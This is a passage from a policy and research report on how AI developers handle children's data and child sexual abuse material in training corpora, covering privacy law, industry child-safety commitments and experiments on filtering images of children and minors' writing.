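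The FTC states, in commentary quoted by the Data Protection Report (2025), that disclosing a child's information to third parties to train AI is "not integral to the website or online service". Such disclosures need separate parental consent. The amended COPPA rule also counts facial templates and voiceprints as personal information and forbids keeping children's data indefinitely, according to Akin Gump's *New COPPA Obligations for AI Technologies Collecting Data from Children* (2025).

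Under these rules, a homework app that sold pupils' essays to an AI developer would need separate consent from the parents of every pupil under 13. It could also need that consent to send the essays to an outside age classifier whose owner trained on them. The quoted commentary does not address an app that trains its own model on the essays, though the general rules on consent and retention still apply. COPPA does not protect 14-year-olds. It probably also doesn't cover a developer who scrapes an 11-year-old's essay from a public blog, because the developer has not collected it from the child through an online service.

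COPPA also gives general-audience services a reason not to classify their users by age, since they may gain the knowledge that brings them under the rule. A service that never checks can more easily claim ignorance.

On 2 July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority issued a preliminary ban on Meta's use of Brazilian users' personal data to train AI. Human Rights Watch reports that the authority's reasons included the risks to children and people's expectations of privacy when they share data online. The authority lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to changes, but still barred it from using data from minors' accounts. The ban applied to data that Meta held and did not affect the photos of Brazilian children in LAION-5B. Human Rights Watch told a UN committee that Brazilian law did too little to protect children's data and recommended a ban on scraping such data into AI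 systems. A developer could comply with such a ban only by estimating ages or by avoiding sources where children are likely to appear.

In October 2024, Australia's privacy regulator told AI developers not to assume they can train on data just because it is public. This applies to scraped photos of both adults and children. A 2024 law requires the regulator to produce a Children's Online Privacy Code by 10 December 2026. The code is for online services that children are likely to use, so it may do little about scraping by companies that don't run such a service.

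### Classifying everyone or choosing sources

The main argument for classifying is that ignoring children's data does not protect children. If nobody inspects the corpus, a photo captioned with a newborn's name and hospital stays in it, and developers keep training models on that photo. Choosing sources carefully would not reliably remove such photos, because many are on family blogs and general photo-sharing sites.

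Developers already run software over every document to detect spam, language and quality. An estimated age is more sensitive than these labels because it describes a person rather than a page, and that person may be easy to trace from the same page.

Another argument, made by both Kireev and colleagues and Creţu and colleagues, is that abusers gain little because they may already have collections of children's pictures or can sort images by hand. This is a fairly convincing defence of publishing a detection method, since anyone can use a vision model to check whether a picture contains a child. It is a weaker defence of publishing the flagged addresses from a large corpus, because abusers would then not have to sort the images themselves.

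A developer can instead choose which websites to collect from, so that no individual is given an age label. CNIL, for example, recommends excluding social networks used mostly by minors. An abuser would learn almost nothing new from a list of well-known teenage sites. The developer could also license photos from agencies that have parental consent, although this would probably yield far fewer pictures than a crawl.

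The objection to choosing sources is that it is crude, since minors and adults use many of the same sites. The developer may also need to check a sample of a site's pages to learn who uses it, which is still classification, though on a much smaller scale.

These methods work best together. A developer can first exclude the sources where children's data are most concentrated, then search the rest for the material most likely to cause harm, such as a photo that shows a child's face and has a name in the caption. Searching text for stated ages is also fairly unintrusive, because it uses only what writers chose to reveal. Inferring the age of every writer in a web corpus is much harder to justify, since most of the writers flagged as minors may well be adults.

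### What safeguards can do

Running the detector on the developer's own computers keeps the data away from outside companies. This takes more hardware and staff time, but good models, such as LLaVA and DeepSeek-V3, are available to download. Local processing doesn't address objections to the inspection itself, and CNIL did not consider it enough in the tobacco shops.

Keeping data only briefly reduces the damage from a leak. A detector can estimate the ages of the people in a picture, decide whether to flag it, and discard the estimates and vectors within seconds. Marshalkin wants regulators to treat such temporary processing differently from stored templates. This distinction makes sense for privacy, but under the ICO's guidance, data can be biometric even if it is deleted quickly.

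The developer can also delete the scores after filtering and keep only summary figures, such as the number of flagged images and the error rates measured on a sample. This makes mistakes harder to investigate. It also does little to protect privacy if the developer keeps the unfiltered corpus, because comparing it with the filtered one shows which items were removed.

A developer may still need to keep some record of the removed images. Downloading the dataset again from the original public list of addresses would bring them back, unless the developer reruns the detector or keeps a blocklist. Storing the blocked addresses as ordinary hashes hides very little, since anyone can hash every address on the public list and look for matches. A keyed hash, which also depends on a number called the key, prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

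Synthetic faces can replace some photos of real children in tests. Kireev and colleagues mention two public collections of AI-generated children's faces, one with 188,000 images and the other with 10,000. Testing on them exposes no real child's photo, although the generators may have learned from photos of real children. But both collections contain only faces, so they cannot be used to test whether a detector finds a child who is facing away or drawn in a cartoon. A synthetic face also has no true age, because it doesn't belong to a real person.

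A developer could use synthetic faces to discard weak detectors early, then test the best ones on a small set of real pictures obtained with consent. Adults could donate their own childhood photos, along with the dates they were taken. This would give the developer actual ages and, for pictures with no other child in them, consent from the person shown. Old family photos may differ from what children post today, so the error rates for recent images would still be uncertain.

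## What developers do with flagged material

The obvious choice is to delete a flagged item, but a developer can also drop the whole site it came from, hide the child's identity, or keep the pictures of children and remove adult sexual content instead. AI companies' public accounts of these choices mostly concern CSAM, with much less about minors' writing or ordinary photos of children.

### Choices after a flag

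Few of the options serve every purpose:

| Response | Removing illegal imagery | Protecting a child's privacy | Limiting what an image model can generate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the item | yes | yes | in part |
| Drop the whole source | in part | in part | very little |
| Blur faces | no | in part | no |
| Strip names from captions | no | in part | no |
| Remove only adult sexual content | in part | no | in part |
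| Send the item to a reviewer | advisable before reporting it | useful for doubtful cases | too slow for most corpora |

Deleting an item also removes whatever else it contains. A forum page with one comment by a 15-year-old may also have 40 by adults, so a developer who can tell the comments apart should delete only the teenager's. Wrong deletions are hard to notice because nobody looks at what is missing from a corpus. The developer can catch them by labelling a random sample of the flagged items before deleting anything. On CC3M, such a sample would have shown that about three quarters of the flagged images contained no child. An automated filter may also be more likely to find abuse images of light-skinned children than of dark-skinned children, according to Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), so developers should test it on each group.

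Dropping a source takes almost no computing, but it also removes all the harmless material from that source. Excluding the company that hosts school newspapers, for example, would remove a lot of local reporting from the corpus. This kind of error shows up only when someone compares the excluded sites with what the model lacks. Failing to list a site that should be excluded is even harder to notice. The audit of LAION-5B traced some known abuse images to mainstream social networks, which few developers would exclude altogether.

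Blurring faces keeps a picture usable for training and makes the people in it harder to recognise. It would not have protected the two Brazilian sisters in the hospital photo, because the caption and the file's data gave their names. A model can still learn the shape of a child's body from a blurred picture, and it may learn to generate blurred faces. Developers can fairly easily measure how many faces the blurring missed by running another face detector over a random sample, as Hong and colleagues did with CommonPool.

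Developers can remove everyone's names from captions, as Google did when it replaced the names in CC3M with words like "actor". This avoids having to work out who is a child, but the model then cannot learn what a named public figure looks like. Software that searches for names also misses unusual ones and deletes ordinary words such as "rose" and "hunter". A reviewer can find both errors by comparing a sample of captions before and after the names are removed. Names also appear inside pictures, for example on a birth certificate or a football shirt, and a caption without a name may still identify a child's school.

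If developers remove only adult sexual content, an image model can still learn to depict families and classrooms. However, this does not protect the privacy of the children in those pictures, and the filter may also remove medical images, paintings and sex education material. Developers may notice errors only after training. Creţu and colleagues note that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2 excluded images with high scores for explicit content, but that other researchers later showed the model could still generate such content.

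Human reviewers can catch a detector's mistakes before the developer deletes or reports anything. Amazon's photo-storage service has reviewers verify matches between customers' uploads and lists of known abuse images, and it reported 21,437 images in 2025. Amazon did not have reviewers verify matches in its training data that year, and later had to retract more than a million reports. The company says it has since improved its detection and substantially reduced the false positive rate, but gives no new figure.

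Review costs money, and Thorn warns that looking at abuse images can also cause reviewers long-term trauma. It recommends support programmes for them, and suggests a shared collection of cleaned datasets so that people don't have to review the same images again for every open model. Reviewers also make mistakes, especially about people close to 18. Having two people label the same items separately will reveal many of these mistakes, but not the ones they both make.

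### Keeping children apart from adult sexual content

Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a nonprofit that works on responsible technology, launched their Safety by Design principles in April 2024. They wrote the principles with several companies, including Amazon's cloud business, Stability AI (which develops Stable Diffusion) and Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. The principles cover a model's development, release and maintenance.

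Under the principles, developers should avoid training data sources with a known risk of abuse material, check for such material, and remove and report any they find. The principles also cover legal but sexualised images of children, grooming messages, and text that promotes sexual interest in children, all of which Thorn includes in its broader category of child sexual exploitation material. Developers of text-only models therefore also have material to check for.

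Under the principles, developers of image, video and audio generators should also address the risk that a model trained on both depictions of children and adult sexual content will combine them. Thorn's detailed recommendation is narrower. It applies only to open models, whose developers should make "best efforts" to keep both kinds of content from appearing in the same training data. Thorn does not explain this restriction, but a likely reason is that the developer of a closed model can also check users' prompts and the model's outputs, whereas anyone who downloads an open model can run it without those checks.

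The recommendation is stricter for de-aging models, which film-makers use to make actors look younger. Their training data should contain no adult sexual content, because someone could use such a model to turn pornography of adults into images that appear to show children. For all these models, Thorn expects separation to have a "significant" effect, the higher of its two ratings. It acknowledges that removing too much could make a model worse at unrelated tasks.

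The recommendation mostly leaves open whether to remove images of children or sexually explicit content. A perfect filter for either would also remove CSAM, which contains both. Creţu and colleagues chose to remove images of children because "person under 18" is a narrower and less ambiguous category than "sexually explicit conduct", which is hard to define and therefore hard to detect.

Most companies that describe a content filter remove nudity or pornography rather than images of children. They have commercial reasons for this, since many customers want a model that can draw a family but not one that generates pornography. The experiments on child filtering therefore do not directly test what these companies do.

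### What the companies report

Eleven companies have signed up to the principles and agreed to report their progress. *Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) is the first annual report on all of them, covering April 2024 to April 2025. Some companies answered a survey, and others pointed to their own publications. Thorn did not check any of the information. The table combines entries from the report with Stability AI's own account.

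| Company | Reported treatment of training data | Children kept apart from adult sexual content? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removes CSAM and other harmful content; reduces processing of personal data | Not mentioned |
| Google | Uses hash matching and child-safety classifiers at several stages | Not mentioned |
| Meta | Filters for CSAM, with exceptions for some sources | Not mentioned |
| Stability AI | Filters adult content; avoids adult sites; has checked a subset against hash lists | Pledged, but no separate step described |
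| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity from image data; excludes some domains | Only as a result of removing nudity |
| Anthropic | Had begun filtering explicit content from crawled images; was setting up hash matching | Only as a result of that filter |
| Metaphysic | Has people review every item | Yes, with automated detectors |

OpenAI's entry on training data is a single sentence. A reader cannot tell from it whether "other harmful content" includes legal pornography, and so whether OpenAI's image models are trained on both kinds of content.

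Google says many of its datasets come from sources that already have protections, such as Google Search, which removed more than a million web addresses for CSAM in 2024. In 2025 Google still found CSAM while preparing training datasets and reported it to NCMEC, so data evidently needs to be scanned even when its source has protections.

Meta's exceptions depend heavily on such protections. It does not filter datasets that people have fully reviewed, or data from platforms that it believes screen for CSAM. Its criteria for platforms include whether their terms prohibit CSAM and whether they publicly say that they look for it. A platform can meet both criteria and still miss abuse images, as the LAION-5B audit suggests. When Meta (2024) joined the initiative, it committed to the principles "to be applied as appropriate", which leaves it considerable discretion.

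In its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*, Stability AI commits to separating children from adult sexual content in the training data for its image, video and audio models, without Thorn's "best efforts" qualification. But its annual report describes only filters for adult content and a policy of not collecting from adult sites. Perfect filters would achieve the separation, but the company publishes no error rates. It also checked a subset of its training data against hash lists from Thorn and the Internet Watch Foundation and found no CSAM. It doesn't give the size of the subset, so the result is weak evidence about the rest.

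Mistral AI reports having checked all of its datasets for abuse and exploitation material. Portnoff and Simpson note that this refers to Mistral's filtering of explicit content. Such a filter can miss CSAM, which often has low production quality and may hide where the abuse took place. It can also miss sexualised pictures of clothed children. Mistral does not publish its classifiers' performance, although separation matters less for its own models because another company provides its image generation.

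Anthropic was still setting up hash matching at the time of the report and had no models that could generate images, video or audio. By January 2026 it had told Bloomberg that it scanned its training data. Amazon wrote to Senator Grassley in April that it scans "non-proprietary, public web data", which leaves open what it does with data it owns or licenses.

Only Metaphysic's entry in the progress report describes separating the two kinds of content. The company makes photorealistic video for film studios, and the studios supply all the training data. They have to guarantee that the data contains nothing illegal and that the people shown have agreed to its use. A developer with billions of scraped images can't get such guarantees or have people look at every image.

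Metaphysic says its detectors of sexual content are about 95% accurate and that its age-estimation tools generally perform less well. The 95% figure is hard to interpret because, if 5% of the footage were sexual, a program that never flagged anything would also be 95% accurate. Metaphysic would have to publish the detection and false positive rates for both kinds of tool for anyone to judge how well the separation works.

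Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), a review of the first year, concludes that more companies need ways to deal with combinations of harmless pictures of children and adult sexual content. It adds that the need extends to every kind of data, including text, which the original recommendation did not cover. For example, a language model could learn about children from school stories and about sex from erotic fiction.

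### Minors' posts and chats

The progress report's entries on training data don't mention ordinary posts or conversations by minors. OpenAI's statement that it reduces the processing of personal data doesn't distinguish children's data from adults'.

When Meta trains on posts, it excludes the accounts of users under 18. This is a form of dropping a source and has the same weaknesses. Posts by a 14-year-old who registered as a 20-year-old stay in the training data, and so do children's pictures on adults' accounts, as Meta's privacy director acknowledged to the Australian inquiry in 2024. Meta could estimate how common those pictures are by running a child detector on a sample of adults' public photos. Measuring how many minors registered as adults would be harder, because Meta would have to infer ages from posts or account activity.

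Stability AI requires its users to be at least 18. It lists public web data, data from partners and synthetic data as the primary sources for its models, so users' prompts and uploads do not appear to be a main source. The age limit offers little protection on its own, since a minor can agree to the terms anyway.

A chatbot company that trains on conversations could use age prediction to leave out those of suspected minors. At the 12% error rate that the Wall Street Journal reported for OpenAI's system, about one in eight minors' accounts would remain in the training data. The company could lower that share by also excluding every account whose owner's age was in doubt. This would burden adults much less than moving them to a restricted version of the chatbot, because they would notice no change in the service. The main drawback would be losing some adults' conversations as training data.

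### Laws and codes

US law requires providers of electronic communication or remote computing services to report and preserve CSAM, but not to search for it. Thorn therefore advises developers to ask a lawyer whether they count as such providers.

The *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025*, which Senators John Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced in the U.S. Senate on 22 July 2025, would make screening easier. It would give NIST a year to publish a voluntary framework for detecting, removing and reporting CSAM in training datasets. The framework would be for AI developers and companies that collect training data. It would cover only datasets made with web crawlers or scraping tools, which would exclude most licensed photo collections and users' own chats.

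In return, nobody could sue a developer for detecting, removing or reporting the material in line with the framework, unless the developer acted with intentional misconduct, recklessness or gross negligence. The bill contains no exemption from the criminal law on possession, so it might not help an outside auditor who is afraid to open a suspicious image. In June 2026, Congress.wiki's *PROACTIV Artificial Intelligence Data Act of 2025* still showed no progress on the bill since the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it before then.

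The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data. *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025), a page by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the duty began on 2 August 2025 and that developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market.

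The summary must describe how the developer detected and removed illegal content, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The news site PYMNTS gives child sexual abuse material as an example of such content. Because the template requires a narrative, a developer may be able to comply without publishing any error rates. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has had the power to check compliance and order corrections. WilmerHale adds that the European Commission will not audit the content of the data, though it can act on complaints and on alerts from a scientific panel.

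The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these models. Thorn, which contributed to the code, says its input helped secure requirements to document the removal of CSAM from training data and to treat CSAM as a systemic risk. Companies that sign must keep their documentation for at least ten years after a model's release, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The documentation is not automatically public, and under the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, the AI Office receives the information intended for it only on request.

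The code's documentation commitments do not apply to free and open-source models unless the EU classifies them as posing systemic risk. Many smaller open image models could therefore be exempt, although Thorn's recommendation to separate depictions of children from adult sexual content in training data is for open models.

A technical standard may eventually give more detailed guidance. Thorn led the creation of a working group at IEEE, an engineering association, to turn Safety by Design into a recommended practice. In September 2025 the group voted to send its draft to a ballot. Like the Senate bill, the draft is about protecting children from abuse. A developer deciding what to do with a 15-year-old's blog or a named child's birthday photo still has to rely mainly on privacy law, which rarely specifies how to screen a corpus.

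## What removal changes in the trained model

An image model can combine things it learned from different pictures to generate something it has never seen. A model trained on many pictures of astronauts and many of horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse, even if no training picture shows both. Removing every abuse image from a corpus may therefore not prevent a model from generating such images if the corpus still contains both ordinary pictures of children and adult sexual content.

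IWF (2026) found more AI-generated abuse imagery in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, but this count does not show which models people used or how developers had filtered the training data.

### Training with and without pictures of children

A drastic solution is to remove every picture of a person from the training data. Creţu and colleagues cite GLIDE, an earlier image model whose developers did this and found that it could not generate people. Few customers would want such a model, so Creţu and colleagues tested whether removing only the pictures of children is enough.

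For each of two image-caption datasets, CC3M and LAION-Face, the researchers trained one model on the full dataset and another on the filtered version, which still contained images of children that the filter had missed. Both models in each pair had the same design and starting values and received their data in the same order, so any difference between them should come from the filtering.

The researchers trained only one of each model's three parts on these datasets. They took the other two, which interpret the written request and compress the images, from existing models, a common practice because training everything is expensive. The part that interprets requests had presumably already learned something about the word "child" from data that nobody had filtered for this experiment.

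Testing for abuse imagery would have been illegal and unethical, so the researchers tested whether the models could generate images of a child wearing glasses. They chose glasses because glasses change a person's appearance and can affect whether viewers think the person is a child. They expected the same to be true of abuse imagery.

Raters recruited online looked at 100 images from each unfiltered model and 900 from each filtered one. They stated how confident they were that an image showed a child wearing glasses, on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3, and estimated the person's age. An image counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident. If a share *r* of a model's images are successes, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is:

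1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

Creţu and colleagues measured difficulty by the smallest *n* that makes this chance at least 95%. The second row of the table shows success rates derived from that *n*.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed with the filtered model | 12 | 9 |
| Success rate per attempt that this implies | 22–24% | 28–31% |
| Fall in raters' confidence after filtering, in points | 2.4 | 2.1 |
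| Average age in successful images, unfiltered model | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Average age in successful images, filtered model | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Age difference after allowing for image style and quality | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |

Filtering had a clear but small practical effect. The filtered models took only a few more attempts than the unfiltered ones, and someone determined to misuse a model would not give up after 12 attempts.

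The change in age is larger. Older teenagers are the hardest children to detect, so they may have made up many of the children left in the data, but the researchers did not test this explanation. An average age of 15 is still well below 18, so most of these images would legally count as images of children. But children look younger in the unfiltered models' images, which matters in some American states, where penalties are heavier if the child is younger.

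The filtered LAION-Face model needed fewer attempts than the filtered CC3M model. Creţu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger datasets make filtering less effective. But size may not be the only reason, because children also made up a larger share of the filtered LAION-Face images than of the filtered CC3M images.

The researchers tested what a perfect filter could achieve by asking an existing version of Stable Diffusion to draw a Pokémon character that first appeared after the model was trained. None of their descriptions produced the character, which suggests that a perfect filter could block direct requests. But a cartoon creature is probably easier to block than a child, because a model that has learned what adults look like has already learned most of what is needed to draw a smaller person. Later modification of open models undid most of the protection, even for the Pokémon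 character.

### Playgrounds, women and mothers

Pictures of children also show other things, and a filter removes those too. Creţu and colleagues chose three subjects that often appear with children, generated 50 images of each with every model and had raters compare them:

| Subject | Was it harder to generate after filtering? | Did its appearance change? |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Yes on LAION-Face, no on CC3M | Not reported |
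| Woman | No | More paintings and other stylised images on LAION-Face |
| Mother | No, and sometimes easier | Older on both datasets; more stylised on LAION-Face |

The researchers suggest that LAION-Face lost most of its playground pictures because every picture in it contains a face, and the faces in playground pictures usually belong to children. Most of CC3M's images contain no people, so enough pictures of empty playgrounds probably remained. Mothers may have become easier to generate because the remaining pictures of them contained fewer children, giving the model a simpler subject to learn. These explanations are plausible, but nobody has tested them. The researchers also noticed more head coverings in the filtered models' pictures of mothers, though they did not measure this.

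The filter had mistakenly removed many pictures without children, which could have caused the side effects. The researchers therefore trained two more models with filters that made fewer such mistakes but missed slightly more children. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked significantly more stylised. On CC3M, however, fewer playgrounds appeared and mothers looked more stylised with the new filter, but not with the old one. With 50 images per subject and so many comparisons, some of these differences may be due to chance. A developer could not have predicted from either filter's error rates which subjects would be affected.

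A general test of image quality would probably have missed these changes. Creţu and colleagues used a standard measure of how far a model's images differ from real ones, on four datasets with a broad range of subjects, and found a significant change in only two cases. A developer who filters out children therefore needs to test related subjects one by one.

The researchers expect larger datasets to reduce the difficulty with playgrounds, because more pictures of them would remain after filtering. They expect changes in appearance to persist, because a filter removes some kinds of pictures more often than others at any dataset size. For example, if young mothers appear with children more often than older mothers do, the mothers left in the dataset would be older on average. The researchers did not train a model large enough to check either prediction.

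### What the glasses can't show

Abuse imagery is more complex than a picture of a child wearing glasses. Almost every picture of someone wearing glasses shows a face, but some abuse images don't. The researchers say a model may be better or worse at one than the other, and that they can't legally test this. The testing defence in Britain's Crime and Policing Act could eventually allow authorised organisations to do so.

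Ordinary datasets also contain images of children who wear glasses. The unfiltered models had almost certainly learned from some of these, and a few probably remained among the images of children that the filter missed. The models may therefore have learned the combination at least partly from direct examples, whereas a corpus without any abuse imagery would contain no direct examples of abuse. This could make the stand-in easier to generate than something a model has to combine entirely from separate concepts.

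The models were also small, and their design dates from 2022. They learned from tens of millions of images at most, while commercial models learn from billions. Creţu and colleagues expect larger models to need fewer attempts, because more images of children would get past the filter and because larger models are better at combining concepts. This seems likely, but it extrapolates from two datasets. Larger developers may also be able to afford better detectors.

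Success also depended on the judgement of raters, who did not always agree on whether an image showed a child. A different group of raters might have produced a somewhat different number of attempts, but the number would have to be much higher than 12 to be a serious obstacle.

### Filtering as one layer

Creţu and colleagues tested filtering on its own, but a company that runs a closed model can also refuse suspicious requests, check images before showing them to users and close accounts. Filtering could make these safeguards more effective, because the company has more chances to notice a user who needs more attempts.

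In an invented example, a filtered model succeeds in 22% of attempts, so a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 12 attempts. If a separate check blocks 99% of the successful images, only 0.22% of attempts produce an image that reaches the user, and the same chance takes about 1,360 attempts. With that check, an unfiltered model that succeeded three times as often would take about 450. Filtering therefore adds about 900 attempts when the check is in place, but fewer than ten without it.

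This calculation is valid only if the check works equally well on both models' images. It might not, because the children in the filtered model's images look older and an automated check may be more likely to classify them as adults. Creţu and colleagues also warn that determined users can spread their attempts over several accounts. They did not measure filtering combined with other defences, but they call for research on it.

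Anyone can run an open model without these safeguards, so protection depends more on filtering, although filtering is also easier to undo there. For a closed model, the decision depends more on whether a modest extra layer of protection is worth the lost training images and the side effects on subjects such as playgrounds.

### Children's speech and students' essays

There is much less evidence about text. Nobody appears to have trained the same language model with and without minors' writing from the web and compared the results. The closest experiment used transcripts of young children talking at home.

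Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained very small models on these transcripts. For ten children, they compared removing the child's own speech from the training data with removing the same amount of speech at random. Without the child's speech, the models were worse at predicting new speech by 0.26 bits per word, which means they gave the correct word a probability about 16% lower on average. Scores on a grammar test hardly changed.

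Part of this loss is unsurprising if the new speech included the child's own, because a model predicts a speaker better after training on that speaker. Another experiment in the same study suggests that vocabulary matters most. Models predicted speech from the home they were trained on much better than speech from other homes, and about 95% of this advantage came from words that the worse-performing model had not seen in training. These words, which could include names and terms used in only one household, made up about 6% of the test.

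Feng and Frank also kept the total at 100,000 words and varied how many children the words came from. Using words from 18 children instead of one improved prediction of speech from the whole group by roughly 0.36 bits per word, again without a clear gain in grammar.

If web text behaves the same way, removing minors' writing would make a model worse at predicting the words and topics that minors use, while its grammar would stay about the same. The effect would probably be much smaller than in the experiment, because adults' writing in a training set of trillions of words would still contain most of teenagers' vocabulary, and a 16-year-old's blog is much closer to adult prose than a toddler's speech is.

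Studies of text for children are even less direct. Feng, Goodman and Frank (2024), in *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?*, compared models trained on 29 million words of adults' speech to children with models trained on other sources, including film subtitles and Wikipedia. They found that the language children hear was not uniquely valuable for training. *KidLM* (2024) describes a model trained on a collection of children's texts. The model handled text for lower school grades well and avoided generating stereotypes, but the project also changed the training method to emphasise words relevant to children, so the texts alone may not explain the results.

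Current models already imitate inexperienced writers badly. *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Describe Pictures Like Children?* (2025) describes child language as marginal in training data but gives no count. *SWIM* (2026) tested how well models could simulate essays by students of different skill levels. When imitating the weakest writers, a model trained for the task made 84% fewer grammatical errors than real students did. For the strongest writers, the gap was 5%. Claude came close to the weak writers' total number of errors, but mostly by adding spelling and capitalization mistakes to overly simple sentences.

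The study did not check whether the students were under 18, but its results suggest that a model can be trained on quite a lot of weak student writing without learning to write that way. Removing such writing from a general corpus might therefore make little visible difference, except in tools meant to simulate pupils or correct their work.

### How language models portray teenagers

Adults write much of what a language model learns about teenagers, and journalists often write about teenagers when something has gone wrong. According to the University of Washington (2025), Robert Wolfe, a doctoral student there, once asked a model to fill in the blank in a sentence about what a teenager did at school. The model answered "died", where he had expected something like "studied".

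Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Representation Bias of Adolescents in AI* with 15 unfinished sentences about teenagers at school, at home, at work and elsewhere. They had each model complete every sentence 15 times, and asked teenagers in the United States and Nepal to complete the same sentences.

| Who completed the sentences | Share describing social problems |
|---|---|
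| GPT-2 XL (English) | 30% |
| LLaMA-2-7B (English) | 29% |
| American teenagers | under 4% |
| A small Nepali model | 13% |
| Nepalese teenagers | under 1% |

About half of the English models' social problems involved violence, and others involved drug use, mental illness and sexualisation. The American teenagers wrote mostly about homework, video games, sleep and friends. Only 13 teenagers took part, and they may have left unpleasant things out of their answers to adult researchers, but neither point is likely to explain such a large gap.

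Many of the models' completions read like news reports, and some named a news outlet as their source. Wolfe and colleagues conclude that the models learned their portrayal from the media. This is a reasonable inference from the style, but they did not train models on different mixtures of text, so they did not measure the cause.

Removing minors' own writing could worsen a model's portrayal of teenagers, because the model would learn about them almost entirely from adults. The size of the effect depends on how much of the text about teenagers was written by teenagers. Suppose a model reproduces the proportions in its training data, and social problems are described in 30% of all texts about teenage life but only 4% of those by teenagers. Removing the teenagers' texts would raise the overall share from 30% to about 33% if they wrote 10% of the texts, and to about 41% if they wrote 30%.

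Even these invented figures may be too high. Teenagers writing about their own lives mostly write "I", not "the teenager" as a journalist would. A model may not connect an anonymous post about a boring shift at a café with teenagers, in which case removing the post would not change how the model completes a sentence about a teenager.

Both English models are old and, unlike chatbots, were never trained to follow instructions. Later work found a different bias in newer systems from OpenAI, Meta and Stability AI. In one part of *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025), language models rated girls of different races on traits such as "innocent" and "mature", and on traits such as "kind" for comparison. According to Princeton CITP's *Aligned Generative Models Exhibit Adultification Bias*, the systems often depicted Black girls as older, more sexual and more culpable than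 White girls.

A child filter could add to this bias in image models. If the filter used an age estimator that missed older girls from East Africa more often than those from Eastern Europe, as several did in NIST's tests, it would leave fewer pictures of the Eastern European girls in the training data. Nobody has tested whether this changes what a model generates. A developer could test it by comparing the apparent ages of girls from different groups in the model's output before and after filtering.

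### What filters for other kinds of text achieved

Researchers have tested removal much more thoroughly for specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from a corpus, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They used a list of terms to find suspicious documents, and in some versions a classifier then reviewed some of those documents. The strictest version removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. The resulting models showed much less knowledge of the subject, and the researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

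The effect of filtering also lasted through much more subsequent training on the removed subject than the effects of other protection methods did. However, the filtered models could still use the information if it was in the user's request.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical words and passages. With the second method, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Deleting whole documents was less effective, with a fraction of about one-thirtieth. Filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

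For the same loss of medical ability, deleting passages also did less damage to the model's ability in related subjects, such as biology, than deleting whole documents. This supports deleting only a minor's comment, rather than the whole forum page, where a detector can distinguish that comment from the others.

But detecting minors' writing is much harder than detecting medical text. Rathi and Radford's classifier had an F1 of 0.894 for individual words on web text, and another had 0.941 for whole documents. Both could rely on the subject of the text, whereas minors and adults write about the same subjects. Less accurate labels also made filtering less effective in the study. Lowering the threshold to remove more text helped to compensate, but for minors' writing this would delete even more work by adults.

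To explain why only some filters work, O'Brien and colleagues speculate that removing data can suppress precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as being rude, which it can pick up almost anywhere.

If the findings from experiments on other subjects are right and also apply to minors' writing, removing that writing would have mixed results. The name of one girl's school may appear on only two or three pages, so deleting those pages should keep it out of the model. The way teenagers write is a more general pattern, and adults imitate it in novels, scripts and advertisements, so a model trained without any text by minors could probably still produce a convincing teenager's diary.

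### Memorised personal details

Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, including names, addresses and telephone numbers. If a developer removes every copy of a child's details before training, the model can't memorise them. The effect on whether the model memorises other people's details is harder to predict.

In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) found that when they removed some personal details from the training data, the model sometimes memorised others that it had not memorised before. Adding some people's details could increase memorisation of other people's by a factor of up to about 7.5. A model also sometimes memorised a detail only after it encountered similar-looking ones later in training.

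The experiments were not specifically about children. If they apply to children's data, deleting one girl's address at her parents' request might cause the next version of the model to memorise a neighbour's address. Removing personal details on a large scale seems more likely to help overall, because adding them increased memorisation so much, but this too is an inference. To check, a developer should test whether the new model reproduces a sample of the remaining details as well as the deleted ones.

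Models trained on students' writing do not always copy it. In *SWIM*, none of the essays generated for tasks without a shared reading passage closely matched a training essay. But the test compared wording across whole essays, so a model could pass it and still repeat a name or telephone number, the details that would matter most to the student.

### Can a filtered model still recognise a minor?

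A chatbot company may want its model to notice when a user seems to be 13. Removing minors' writing might make this harder, and experiments with toxic text show why.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic writing at first, but were also better at recognising it. When the researchers then steered the models away from toxic writing, those trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text ended up less toxic than those trained on none.

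By analogy, a model never trained on teenagers' posts might be worse at recognizing when a teenager is writing to it. The analogy is imperfect because toxic posts are easier to tell apart from ordinary text than teenagers' posts are from adults'. But that could make examples of teenagers' writing even more important, since the model would have to learn subtler differences.

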